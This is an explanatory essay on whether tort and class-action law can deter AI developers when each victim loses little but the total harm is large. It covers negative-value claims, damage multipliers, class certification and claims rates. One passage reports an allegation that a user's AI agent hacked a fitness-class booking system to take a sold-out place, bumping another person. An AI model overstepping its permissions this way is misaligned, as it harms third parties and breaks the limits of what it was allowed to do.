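# Can liability law deter AI developers when each harm is small but the total is vast?

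## Small harms, large totals and how liability is meant to deter

Liability law determines when a person or company must pay for harming others. The payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, an effect called deterrence. Deterrence depends on somebody suing, so it is weaker when harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people that each loses little even though the total is large. A single AI model can serve millions of people, so one flaw can cause each of them a small loss.

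Suppose a developer (a company that builds an AI model) offers an assistant with a flaw that costs each of 50 million users $4. Together they lose $200 million. The developer could prevent this for $30 million, which would leave society $170 million better off. But hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $4, and if nobody sues, the developer saves $30 million by leaving the flaw alone.

The figures are invented, but the problem is an old one in the economics of law. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) gives a starker example, in which a precaution costing one hundredth of the harm would prevent an otherwise certain harm, but the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. No victim sues, so no injurer takes the precaution. A believable threat to sue would cost almost nothing in this case, because the injurer would take the precaution, the harm would not happen, and nobody would go to court.

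### Torts, damages and externalities

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil defines a tort as a civil wrong that is not a breach of contract, in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024). A factory that poisons a neighbour's well commits a tort, for example, while a shop that fails to deliver a sofa breaches a contract. The victim of a tort can sue, and the usual remedy is damages, a sum of money meant to match the harm.

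Courts are an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell cites estimates that the system uses up a dollar or more in legal and administrative costs for every dollar a victim receives, and ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply. He concludes that the case for liability must rest largely on the incentives it creates. When harm is diffuse, the case rests almost entirely on those incentives, because each user can do without $4 and liability is useful mainly if it leads the next developer to spend the $30 million.

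An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes AI risk this way, because developers create risks that other people bear. The textbook response is to make whoever creates the cost pay it. A developer that has to pay for harm will prevent it whenever prevention costs less. If it expects a bill for $200 million, it will spend $30 million to avoid it. If prevention cost $300 million instead, the developer would let the harm happen and pay, which would also be better for society than spending $300 million to save $200 million. The developer decides which precautions are worthwhile, so no official has to do so with worse information.

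Shavell puts this in a short formula. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if one occurs. Society wants the smallest possible value of

*x + p(x)h*,

the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that pays *h* after every accident faces exactly the same sum, so it chooses the same *x*. In the example, spending nothing makes the harm certain and the sum is $200 million. Spending $30 million removes the harm and the sum is $30 million.

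All of this assumes that the company pays for the harm it causes. If *q* is the enforcement probability, the chance that a wrongdoer ends up paying for a harm, the company's expected cost is *x + q·p(x)h*. The developer will then fix the flaw only if *q* × $200 million is more than $30 million, so *q* must be above 15 percent. Shavell shows that when *q* is low, raising damages to *h/q* brings the expected payment back up to *h*. At a *q* of 5 percent, though, that would take an award of $4 billion for a $200 million harm, which few judges seem likely to approve. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) weighs four considerations in choosing between liability and safety rules: the chance of never facing a suit, who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can afford to pay, and administrative costs.

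The people losing $4 are the developer's own customers, so the market could deter the developer without any courts. Shavell points out that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for a risky one, and the company would lose in sales what it saved on care. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, also expects users to take their business elsewhere, but imperfectly, because some harms are hard to detect and switching has costs. Market pressure is likely to be weak here because people tend to overlook a loss as small as $4.

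People who never chose the product cannot switch to another one. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else, who had no subscription to cancel. The harm from one lost place is trivial, but the total would not be if millions of agents did the same.

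### The rules that decide who pays

Under negligence, the ordinary rule in tort, a company is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that companies owe a duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. Users of the assistant would have to show that a reasonable developer would have spent the $30 million.

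Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm even if it took reasonable care. The users would need to prove only that the assistant caused their loss. Courts mostly apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, but Weil wants it applied to AI developers. With the simple numbers above, the two rules deter equally well because fixing the flaw is the developer's cheapest option under either one.

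Both rules developed around physical injury and property damage. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a paper on chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, notes that tort law offers fewer remedies for purely emotional harm. Remedies are also limited for purely financial loss when a user agreement partly defines the customer's rights. A $4 loss is purely financial, and every user of the assistant will have accepted such an agreement. Lawyers therefore often turn to statutes, especially consumer-protection and privacy laws.

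Some of these statutes contain a private right of action, which lets individuals, and not only the government, sue over a violation. Some also provide statutory damages, a fixed sum that a court awards without proof of how much the plaintiff lost. Plaintiffs then don't have to put a dollar value on an injury that has no obvious price.

A class action is one lawsuit in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. It combines 50 million claims of $4 each into one claim for $200 million, which is worth a law firm's time. A judge must first rule that the claims are similar enough to go forward together, which is called class certification.

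The US Constitution requires anyone who sues in federal court to have standing. The plaintiff must have suffered a real injury, the defendant must have caused it, and the court must be able to remedy it. Lost money counts as a real injury even when the amount is tiny. It is much less clear whether someone suffers a real injury when a company stores a recording of their voice.

### Four kinds of diffuse harm

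Diffuse harms from AI differ in what a victim could prove, and so they run into different parts of the law.

The simplest small harms are provable losses, such as overcharging. In October 2025 Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, sued Microsoft over how it added its AI assistant Copilot to Microsoft 365 subscriptions. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the company told about 2.7 million customers that they could accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. Customers allegedly saw a third option, a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, only after they had started to cancel. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the family plan. If all of those customers would have chosen the Classic plan, the overpayment would total between A$108 million and A$135 million a year.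 The true figure is presumably lower because some customers wanted Copilot, and the ACCC still has to prove its allegations.

The Italian Competition Authority also opened an investigation into the price rise, as did Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in July 2026. The CMA has made no finding, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). In Britain, the personal plan costs £84.99 a year with Copilot and £59.99 without it (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*).

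A loss like this is easy to prove because it is on the customer's bank statement. But customers may not go to court over £25, so deterrence depends first on whether individuals sue and then on whether a class action works. An American case is close in scale to the invented example. Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over AI features for its voice assistant Siri, which it had advertised with the iPhone 16 and then delayed (Gioino, 2026, *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver*). The Next Web puts the number of eligible owners at roughly 36 million and the payment at $25 to $95 per device. Split among all 36 million, the settlement would come to about $7 each before any lawyers' fees, so payments of that size are possible only if most owners never file a claim.

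Intangible injuries, such as the collection of people's face or voice data without consent, involve no direct financial loss. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple paid $95 million to settle a separate lawsuit over Siri, brought by customers who said the assistant had listened in on their conversations without permission. Claimants could get at most $20 per device, for up to five devices, according to AARP. It is difficult to say whether $20 is too much or too little for an overheard conversation, and a settlement does not resolve that question. Intangible injuries are a hard case for statutory damages, which must set an amount where there is no market price. They are also a hard case for standing, since a federal court may decide that the plaintiff has suffered no real injury.

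Some harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose a shop uses an AI filter to screen requests for small refunds. A fair filter would refuse 40 percent of requests, but this one refuses 44 percent of those from one ethnic group. Out of 100,000 requests from that group, it refuses 44,000 instead of 40,000. Bias has therefore denied 4,000 people their refunds, but there may be no way of telling which 4,000. The chance that bias was the reason for any one refusal is 1 in 11, and a civil court normally requires a cause to be more likely than not. All 44,000 customers could lose individual suits even if nobody disputes that the filter is biased. Statistical harms therefore raise the question of whether a class action can rest on proof about a group when proof about each member is unavailable.

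Finally, some harms to society have no individual victim in law. If cheap, slightly wrong AI-written text crowds out better sources, everyone is a little worse informed, but nobody can point to a personal injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that tort law is badly equipped to deal with election interference and damage to the information environment, because neither translates easily into physical injury or property damage.

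Weil agrees, which carries some weight because he argued in a reply to their article that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that liability "cannot realistically address" some plausible harms, especially structural harms and those at the end of very long causal chains. In his example of a long chain, a developer publishes details of how it trained a model. Lagging competitors use them to catch up, the leading labs feel the pressure and take less care, and harm follows. Weil thinks it neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first developer pay for that harm.

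In his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, Weil calls these "legally noncompensable harms" and distinguishes them from catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them. For such catastrophes, he proposes awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have turned out far worse. Nothing similar is available for a harm over which nobody can sue, because *q* is zero and no increase in damages makes up for that. Such harms are a test of government penalties and taxes, the alternatives to private suits. Weil himself favours a tax for the diffuse harms of carbon emissions.

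Weil lists other limits that apply to harms of any size. Liability does not pay for safety research, whose results other companies can use for free. Developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and a court judgment is hard to enforce against a company with few assets within reach. Governments that use AI are often immune from suit.

A claim can fail even when the causal chain is fairly short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also divided among developers, firms that build applications on their models, deployers (companies that put a model to use with customers or staff), and users. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim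 may never learn that AI was involved. They add that harm spread among many victims raises practical obstacles to litigation. The user who lost $4, for example, may have a good claim, but the cost of bringing it is an obstacle.

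## Why people with small losses do not sue

Anyone who is thinking of suing has to compare what the case is likely to bring in with what it will cost. Let *p* be the chance of winning (no longer the chance of an accident, as in Shavell's formula), *h* the person's loss, which a court would award as damages, and *c* the cost of suing. Someone who cares only about the money sues alone only if

*p × h > c*.

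A user who lost $4 can expect to recover no more than $4, even if victory is certain. Suing costs far more. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, estimates that just starting a suit might take 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour, or $5,000. That excludes the plaintiff's own time and the later stages of the case. If the whole suit costs $10,000, the user would spend 2,500 times the most they could win. If all 50 million users sued separately, they would spend $500 billion to recover $200 million.

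The assistant's user has a valid claim that would cost more to bring alone than the user can expect to recover, which lawyers call a negative-value claim. Mullenix (2004), in *Complex Litigation*, gives the classic example of a small overcharge on a phone bill or credit card statement. Lawyers turn such cases away because the award is too small to produce a reasonable fee. A lawyer paid a quarter of the award would earn $1 from the user's case.

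Small-claims courts lower *c* because people can appear without a lawyer, but the filing fee alone is usually more than $4, and so is the value of a morning off work. In much of Europe the loser pays at least part of the winner's legal costs, but that doesn't make a $4 claim worth bringing. If the loser pays everything and each side's costs are $10,000, the user gains $4 by winning and pays $20,000 after losing. Suing makes sense only if *p* × $4 is more than (1 − *p*) × $20,000, so the user would have to be more than 99.98 percent sure of winning.

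### What the developer expects to pay

The developer makes a calculation of its own. Let *N* be the number of victims, *d* the damages for each of them, and *q* the enforcement probability, as before. The developer prevents the harm only if

cost of prevention *< q × N × d*.

If every user has to sue alone, nobody sues and *q* is zero. The right side is then also zero, however many victims there are, so the developer does not spend the $30 million.

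Now suppose that a judge is willing to certify a class action and the users have not signed a class waiver (a contract term that gives up the right to join one). If *q* rises to 0.25, the developer's expected liability is 0.25 × 50 million × $4, or $50 million, so it is now cheaper to spend $30 million on prevention.

That *q* of 0.25 depends on a lawyer being willing to take the case. American class-action lawyers usually pay the costs of a case in return for a share of whatever the class recovers. A lawyer who takes 25 percent of an expected $50 million recovery expects to earn $12.5 million. The lawyer will therefore sue if the case costs $5 million to bring, but not if it costs $15 million. If the lawyer turns the case down, *q* falls back to zero and the developer has no reason to fix the flaw.

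A class can also be too small to attract a lawyer. At these odds the lawyer expects to earn 25 cents per class member, so a case that costs $5 million to bring is profitable only if the class has more than 20 million members. A flaw that cost 10 million people $4 each would do $40 million of harm, but no lawyer would take the case.

### Damages larger than the harm

An expected liability of $50 million is enough to make the developer spend $30 million on prevention, but it is only a quarter of the harm. If prevention cost $100 million, society would still gain from it, but the developer would refuse to pay. Raising damages to *h/q* would make expected liability equal the harm. At a *q* of 0.25, damages would be $16 for each $4 loss, or $800 million in all.

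This multiplier is a standard idea in law and economics, and Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, turned it into a rule for courts. They argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages, which are sums on top of the victim's loss, only when the injurer had a good chance of never having to pay. Hylton and Miceli (2005), in *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?*, trace the underlying idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century.

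Polinsky and Shavell note that American courts instead weigh how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is. A careless $4 flaw is not very reprehensible but is very easy to get away with, so the courts' approach adds little deterrence in the cases where the multiplier would be largest. A legislature could write $16 into a statute, though it would have to guess *q*.

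Hylton and Miceli's more basic objection is that *q* depends on the size of the award. If one victim in ten sues, the formula calls for damages of ten times the loss. But an award that large may persuade all ten to sue, and the injurer then pays ten times the harm. In the case of the assistant, no user would sue for less than $10,000. If all 50 million sued for that amount, the developer would owe $500 billion for a $200 million harm.

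The problem is milder in class actions. Raising damages from $4 to $16 raises the lawyer's expected fee from $12.5 million to $50 million, which could justify hiring better experts or attract stronger law firms. If *q* then rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the developer would expect to pay $400 million and would be willing to spend nearly that much to prevent $200 million of harm.

Hylton and Miceli use data from two RAND Corporation studies of civil litigation to estimate that full deterrence would require roughly doubling damages across the American tort system. They put the multiplier at about 1.5 for car accidents and find no justification for a multiplier in medical malpractice. They describe these estimates as preliminary. The estimates also come from a system in which many victims sue, so they are a poor guide to losses of $4.

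Full deterrence may cost more than it saves. In one of Hylton and Miceli's examples, an injury costs the victim $100, and $20 of care lowers its probability from 75 to 25 percent. A lawsuit costs each side $61. If victims can sue, injurers take care, and the total expected cost is $20 plus a quarter of $222, or $75.50. If victims cannot sue, injurers take no care, and the expected cost is $75. Society is 50 cents better off without the suits, even though $20 of care prevents $50 of expected harm. This is a serious argument against encouraging separate suits over modest losses. It has much less force against one class action covering 50 million people, because even if each side spent $5 million, the total would be a small part of the $170 million that prevention would save.

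### When even a large loss is too small

A claim can also have negative value because *c* is high. Suppose a lender's AI model wrongly rejects a small firm's loan application and the firm loses $100,000 as a result. If the case costs $30,000 to litigate, the owner should sue if the chance of winning is above 30 percent. If it costs $200,000, the owner should not sue even if winning is certain.

Disputes about AI can easily end up closer to the higher figure. The owner may have to prove how the model reached its decision and what was wrong with it, and can learn very little about either from a rejection letter. The owner's lawyers will need to get documents and data from the lender through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. If the lender bought the model from a vendor, the lawyers will need evidence from the vendor too. Both companies may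 fight hard to keep the details from competitors.

Then experts have to test the model. They might run it on pairs of applications that differ in only one respect and see whether the answer changes. The lender will hire its own experts to attack the method. How much expert work the owner has to pay for depends on the legal rule, because proving negligence generally takes more evidence about the model's design than a strict liability claim does.

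Much of the work would be the same for every firm that the model wrongly rejected. If 1,000 firms split the $200,000, each would pay $200.

The lender gets this saving automatically, because it can use one defence against everybody. Rosenberg and Spier, in *Incentives to Invest in Litigation and the Superiority of the Class Action*, show that this biases separate lawsuits in the defendant's favour, because the defendant invests according to the total of all claims while each plaintiff invests according to one. If 1,000 owners each claim $100,000, the lender has $100 million at stake and can justify spending several million on experts, but no single owner can justify spending even $100,000. This lowers each owner's chance of winning, which makes *p × h* smaller just when *c* is large. In their model, a class action removes the bias because both sides then invest according to the total.

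### Waiting for somebody else

Even when a claim is large enough to be worth bringing alone, victims may not sue, because each would rather somebody else went first. Public Citizen's *Positive-value claims and class-action deterrence* describes a paper in which the law professor Keith Hylton models this problem. In the model, without class actions, the probability that a given victim sues falls geometrically towards zero as the number of victims grows. Liability still deters companies to some extent, but they take too little care, and the shortfall grows with the number of victims. The result holds even if victims expect a court to gather their cases in one place.

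The volunteer's dilemma, a simpler textbook game, helps to show why. Suppose that one successful lawsuit would lead a developer to pay every victim $30,000, and that whoever brings it must spend $10,000. A lone victim would sue and gain $20,000. With two victims, each would prefer the other to sue, and would then collect $30,000 without spending anything. If they cannot coordinate, then in equilibrium each sues with a probability of two-thirds, which makes suing and waiting equally attractive.

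With ten victims, that probability falls to about 11 percent each, and with a hundred to about 1 percent. It falls faster in Hylton's model. The chance that nobody sues rises from 11 percent with two victims to 30 percent with ten and 33 percent with a hundred. So with a hundred victims, the developer pays nothing a third of the time, even though every claim is worth three times what it costs to bring. Real victims can also watch each other. Some will wait until a suit appears and then join it to share the costs, so one early filer with a large loss can bring in many others.

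This kind of free riding matters for larger AI losses, such as those from the rejected loans. It does not change whether the user who lost $4 sues, because that user would not sue even as the only victim.

People with small losses overlook how a lawsuit could benefit others. In *Why Enable Litigation?*, Rubenstein (2006) describes a lawsuit over a small claim as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. People tend to produce too few public goods. If one user spent $10,000 on a lawsuit and won $4, the judgment might lead other developers to fix similar flaws and might clarify what the law requires of them, but the user would bear the whole cost and receive almost none of the benefit.

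Rubenstein sorts these wider benefits into the effects of court decrees, settlements and the threat of suit, and effects on institutions. He considers compensation relatively unimportant in small-claims class actions and thinks they involve very little collective action. That fits the example, in which the lawyer does the work in the hope of a fee and nearly all of the 50 million users do nothing.

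More lawsuits are not always better. *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell, 1982) argues that people may sue too often, because they ignore the legal costs they impose on the defendant and the courts, or too rarely, because they ignore the deterrence their suits provide.

Shavell later gave a numerical example of each possibility. In the first, an accident costs a victim $1,000, and a $10 precaution would cut its probability from 10 percent to 1 percent. Suing costs the victim $3,000 and defending costs the injurer $2,000. Victims don't sue because suing costs more than they lost, so injurers don't take the precaution, and the expected loss is $100. If victims did sue, injurers would take the precaution, and the expected cost would fall to $10 plus 1 percent of $6,000, or $70. Suits would be worthwhile despite $5,000 in legal costs over each $1,000 loss, because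 the threat of them would prevent nine in ten accidents.

In the other example, the loss is $10,000 and no precaution could prevent it. Victims sue because it pays them to, but the legal costs do not improve safety. Suits over AI flaws that no developer could have prevented would be wasteful in the same way, at least for deterrence. The assistant's flaw is closer to the first example because the developer could remove it for $30 million.

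### Suits that aim only at a settlement

Companies tend to worry more about weak claims that people file than about good claims that nobody files. Economists use the term "negative expected value suit" for any suit that would lose the plaintiff money if it went to judgment. A suit that costs $10,000 to bring over a $4 loss fits this definition, but economists mainly study plaintiffs who file such suits anyway, hoping the defendant will settle. Those plaintiffs' claims may have little merit, whereas the assistant's users have a good claim but do not sue.

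*Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement, 2009) reviews several explanations for why a defendant might pay somebody who has no reason to go to trial. The defendant may not know how strong the claim is, or may have to spend money on its defence before the plaintiff has spent anything. Evidence that emerges during the case could also turn a losing case into a winning one. Another explanation is that the plaintiff can pay for the case in stages.

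Lucian Bebchuk argued in 1996 that a plaintiff can credibly threaten a suit that would cost more than its expected judgment if the costs are spread over stages. Suppose that a claim has an expected judgment of $70,000 and that litigation costs each side $100,000, half in each of two stages. A plaintiff who went all the way would expect to lose $30,000. But once the plaintiff has spent the first $50,000, another $50,000 buys an expected $70,000, so the plaintiff would carry on. The defendant would then face an expected loss of $120,000, including its own remaining costs, while the plaintiff would expect to gain $20,000 by continuing. If they split the difference, they settle for $70,000. The plaintiff would spend the first $50,000 to get that settlement, so the defendant has a reason to settle before the case begins.

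Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007) reject this conclusion in *Advantage Defendant*. They argue that sunk costs lend credibility to a defendant's threat to mount a defence that costs more than it saves, but not to a plaintiff's threat to sue.

Whoever is right, the tactic is useless for a $4 claim, because it would work only if even the final stage cost less than $4. The developer could also end the matter at any time by paying the $4.

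A class action makes weak claims large as well as strong ones. Suppose a lawyer files a flimsy case on behalf of all 50 million users, with a 2 percent chance of winning. The expected judgment is $4 million and the lawyer's share of that is $1 million, so the lawyer would expect to lose money on a trial that costs them $5 million. But if the developer believes the lawyer will go to trial, and its own defence would also cost $5 million, it would rather settle for anything up to $9 million. Such settlements do little to deter harm, because a careful developer may have to pay them too.

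*Litigation with negative expected value suits* (Deck, Pecorino and Solomon, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment on how often people follow through on such threats. In the experiment, a plaintiff's settlement demand could signal how strong the case was. The study compared how people behaved when every case was worth taking to trial and when some were not. In theory, adding cases that are not worth taking to trial should ruin the signal. Plaintiffs with such cases cannot believably threaten to go to trial, so defendants should reject more demands, and more cases should end in a dispute.

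When no plaintiff had a losing case, people behaved largely as the theory predicts. Adding losing cases did not stop demands from signaling the strength of a case, nor did it make disputes more common. Defendants became more likely to reject demands that revealed a case's strength, but the increase was smaller than predicted. Plaintiffs dropped losing suits only three-quarters of the time.

The other quarter went ahead at an expected loss, so people do not strictly follow *p × h > c*. Some will sue out of anger or principle, or because they misjudge their chances. But participants in a laboratory usually play for small sums, while pursuing a real lawsuit over $4 would mean losing thousands of dollars. Even if one user in a million did so, the developer would face only 50 suits. It would owe $200 in damages and, at $10,000 a case, $500,000 in defence costs, and would still save more than $29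 million by not fixing the flaw.

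## Class actions and harms provable only for a group

In a class action, the assistant's 50 million users don't each have to decide whether to sue. The result binds everyone the flaw affected unless they opt out, and hardly anyone does. *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a Federal Trade Commission staff study of 149 settlements, found that 0.01 percent of the people who received a notice opted out. At that rate, 5,000 of the 50 million users would opt out.

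### From complaint to payment

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the conditions for a class action in federal court. The class must be too large for all its members to join an ordinary suit, and they must share some question of law or fact (commonality). The named plaintiffs must have claims typical of the class and represent the other members fairly. If the class wants damages, the shared questions must also outweigh the individual ones (predominance), and a class action must be a better way to resolve the dispute than the alternatives.

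The Supreme Court made commonality harder to show in Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), a suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women who said the retailer discriminated against them in pay and promotion. Wal-Mart left those decisions largely to local managers, and the majority held that the women had not shown any "glue" holding the managers' reasons together. Since then, a question has counted as common only if answering it once settles something important for every class member.

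The assistant's users could probably pass this test, because their claims share the questions of whether the flaw existed and whether a reasonable developer would have spent $30 million to remove it. Predominance depends on how the flaw cost them money. If everyone lost $4 through the same billing error, the developer's records would show who lost what. If people lost money only by relying on a wrong answer, the court might have to ask each user what they read and what they did about it.

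Most class actions settle, often before the judge has ruled on certification. In those cases, the judge considers the class and the settlement together. The Northern District of California, which has the federal courts nearest to many AI developers, sets out the steps in its *Procedural Guidance for Class Action Settlements*. Lawyers apply for preliminary approval, an administrator notifies the class so that people can claim, object or opt out, and the lawyers then apply for final approval.

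The judge also sets the lawyers' fee, usually as a share of the settlement. The law professor Brian Fitzpatrick tried to collect every class settlement that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007. He found 688, worth nearly $33 billion, of which about 15 percent went to the lawyers. A typical fee was close to 25 percent, but judges awarded smaller shares of larger settlements. A lawyer who expected only 10 percent of a $50 million recovery might not take the case of the assistant's users, because the $5 million fee would just cover the cost of bringing it.

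Finally, the money has to be distributed. If the company knows who its customers are and what each one lost, the administrator can send them checks. Often the company doesn't know, and people have to fill in a claim form.

### How many people claim

The FTC staff took their data from seven of the largest settlement administrators, and most of the cases dated from 2013 to 2015. Where people had to file a claim, 9 percent of those who received a notice did so in the median case. The average weighted by the number of recipients was 4 percent. An earlier study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found a median of 8 percent in 105 settlements over financial products.

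Claims rates averaged about 10 percent for full notices sent by post with a claim form, 6 percent for postcards and 3 percent for emails. An AI developer would almost certainly use email, so perhaps 1.5 million of the assistant's 50 million users would claim.

The amount offered had no clear effect on how many people claimed, although people were more likely to cash larger checks. But half the settlements offered a median payment of $69 or more, so they are a poor guide to how people would respond to an offer of $4. Many people also misunderstand the notices. In an online experiment by FTC staff, fewer than half the participants realised that an email concerned a settlement or refund, and only 40.5 percent understood how to get the money.

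Public Citizen, a consumer group, concludes from the FTC's findings that settlements should pay people without requiring a claim form wherever possible. An article on the legal news site Mondaq reports that people cash 77 percent of checks sent after they file a claim and 55 percent of checks sent without one. Sending checks to everyone still reaches far more people, because if 9 percent of people file claims, only about 7 percent of the whole group will cash a check.

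More recent claims rates are hard to trust because of fraud. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Class Action Settlements Flooded With Fraudulent Claims by Scammers* (2024), reported that more than 80 million claims filed in 2023 showed significant signs of fraud, up more than 19,000 percent since 2021. The figure came from a payment company, Digital Disbursements, which later reported the first fall in fraudulent claims in its *Digital Payments in Class Actions and Mass Torts* (2025).

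The recent evidence on investors is better. In *Approved Claims Rates in Securities Class Actions*, Yavorsky, Gemayel and Nguyen studied more than 350 settlements from 2015 to 2024 and found that approved claims came to 44 percent of estimated damages in the median case. This is a share of dollars rather than of investors, and a pension fund with millions at stake has a strong incentive to file. For consumers, the FTC's figures remain the best guide.

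### Whether it matters who gets the money

A settlement that pays 3 percent of the victims and gives their lawyer $12.5 million looks like a failure. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the legal scholars John Coffee, Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued that class-action lawyers behave as entrepreneurs rather than as agents of their clients, because no client has enough at stake to supervise them. Such a lawyer might accept a poor deal for the class in return for a good fee, causing a loss that economists call an agency cost.

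Gilles and Friedman (2006), in *Exploding the Class Action Agency Costs Myth*, agree that the lawyers are entrepreneurs but think this is mostly fine. They care about whether the defendant bears the social cost of its actions. They see no good utilitarian reason to care whether people with small claims receive anything, since most of them hardly want the money and anyone with a larger loss can opt out. They also point out that the idea predates its critics, since Harry Kalven and Maurice Rosenfield described the class suit in 1941 as a way of paying lawyers well to defend semi-public rights.

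This is persuasive for a loss of $4, but a low claims rate can still weaken deterrence, depending on what happens to the unclaimed money. Suppose the developer settles for $50 million, of which $12.5 million goes to the lawyer. If the whole settlement goes into a fund, the developer pays the full amount however few people claim. The 1.5 million claimants could then receive $25 each, or the judge could send any leftover money to a charity.

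Some settlements instead let the defendant keep whatever nobody claims. The developer would then pay $6 million ($4 to each of 1.5 million people) plus the lawyer's $12.5 million fee. The total of $18.5 million is less than the $30 million cost of prevention, so a developer that foresaw this settlement would not fix the flaw.

Agency costs can also weaken deterrence, because a class's lawyer may profit from settling for less than the claim is worth. Suppose a claim is worth $50 million and the lawyer receives 25% of any recovery. The lawyer has spent $1 million so far and would have spent $5 million by the end of a trial. Going to trial would bring an expected fee of $12.5 million and an expected profit of $7.5 million. Settling now for $34 million would bring a fee of $8.5 million and the same profit, so the lawyer would do better financially by accepting any offer above $34 million than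 by going to trial.

If the lawyer's share were 50 percent instead of 25, the lowest acceptable settlement would rise to $42 million. Cutting fees to leave more for the class can therefore reduce what the company pays. Gilles and Friedman make this argument about fee rules in general. They say judges designed the rules around compensation, which leads lawyers to settle for too little.

They also take seriously the danger of a "reverse auction", in which several law firms file rival suits and the defendant settles with whichever asks for the least. A law firm that would otherwise earn nothing might accept $10 million for the whole class and take a $2.5 million fee. The settlement would end everyone's claims, and the developer would be $20 million better off than if it had fixed the flaw. A judge has to approve the deal, but neither side has much reason to tell the judge what is wrong with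 it.

Since 2006, the federal rules have moved closer to the critics' position. Dodson, Walker and Prince (2023), in *Preliminary Report on Class-Action Distributions in the Northern District of California*, write that a 2018 amendment to Rule 23 was partly about how much settlements benefit class members. The committee behind it said that the relief "actually delivered" could be a significant factor in setting the lawyers' fee. This gives lawyers a reason to make it easy for class members to claim. But if a judge awarded 25 percent of the $6 million that users collected, the fee would be $1.5 million, and no lawyer would spend $5 million to earn it.

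Class actions and government enforcement suits cost defendants more than $79 billion in 2025, up from $42 billion in 2024, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2026). Companies therefore have reason to fear such suits, but only studies of deterrence can show whether they take more care as a result.

### One algorithm or millions of conversations

AI can make class certification easier or harder, according to Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University. It can make certification easier through what he calls a homogenizing effect, because one algorithm that replaces many human decision-makers treats people more uniformly. If Wal-Mart had used a single program to decide promotions, for example, the women who sued could have tested it for bias, and the result would have been relevant to all of them.

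Lawsuits over pricing software already rely on this effect. RealPage sells software that recommends rents, and renters allege that landlords colluded by letting it set their prices. Landlords used to keep records by hand and phone competitors to ask what they charged, but RealPage's system now covers tens of millions of homes. MultiPlan helps health insurers decide how much to pay doctors and hospitals. It once did this through negotiation, but an estimated 100,000 health plans covering more than 60 million people now use its automated tool, and medical providers are suing over the prices.

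The defendants in the RealPage litigation argue that the software only makes recommendations and each landlord decides whether to follow them. If they are right, the case begins to resemble the one against Wal-Mart, with thousands of separate decisions and nothing connecting them. The renters reply that RealPage policed its recommendations so closely that landlords had little choice.

AI can also have the opposite effect, making customers' claims differ, when it replaces something uniform with something personal. If a broker publishes a misleading web page, every customer sees the same words, but if it uses a chatbot, each customer has a different conversation. Even two customers who ask the same question may get different answers, because developers deliberately add some randomness. A deception claim depends on what the company told people, so the court might have to read millions of transcripts.

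Wilf-Townsend cautions that varied chatbot answers may not make a class any harder to certify, because the human brokers a chatbot replaces also say different things to different customers.

AI could also help courts sort class members. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* proposes using machine learning to do this across many areas of law, so that individual questions no longer prevent certification. In one of the paper's examples, a company sells a negligently designed cancer-screening tool. An expert could run every patient's data through a properly designed tool and see whose result changes. The two sides would argue once about whether the second tool is reliable, instead of bringing doctors to argue about each patient.

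Legislators can also make certification easier. One option Wilf-Townsend discusses is to place liability "upstream", on the developer rather than on whoever used its product. A developer trains a model once, whereas users may do millions of different things with it. In a copyright case, a court may be able to search the training data for each author's work, but might have to examine outputs one at a time to decide which copied too much. In 2025 a federal judge certified a class of authors in a suit over Anthropic's downloading of pirated books. That claim was also upstream, and the company later settled it.

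Colorado's 2024 AI law took the upstream approach to discrimination by requiring developers of certain systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. But the law left enforcement to the state's attorney general, so private lawyers could not bring class actions under it. Holding developers liable can also put the cost on the wrong company. A deployer that could prevent the harm more cheaply may not do so if the developer is liable instead.

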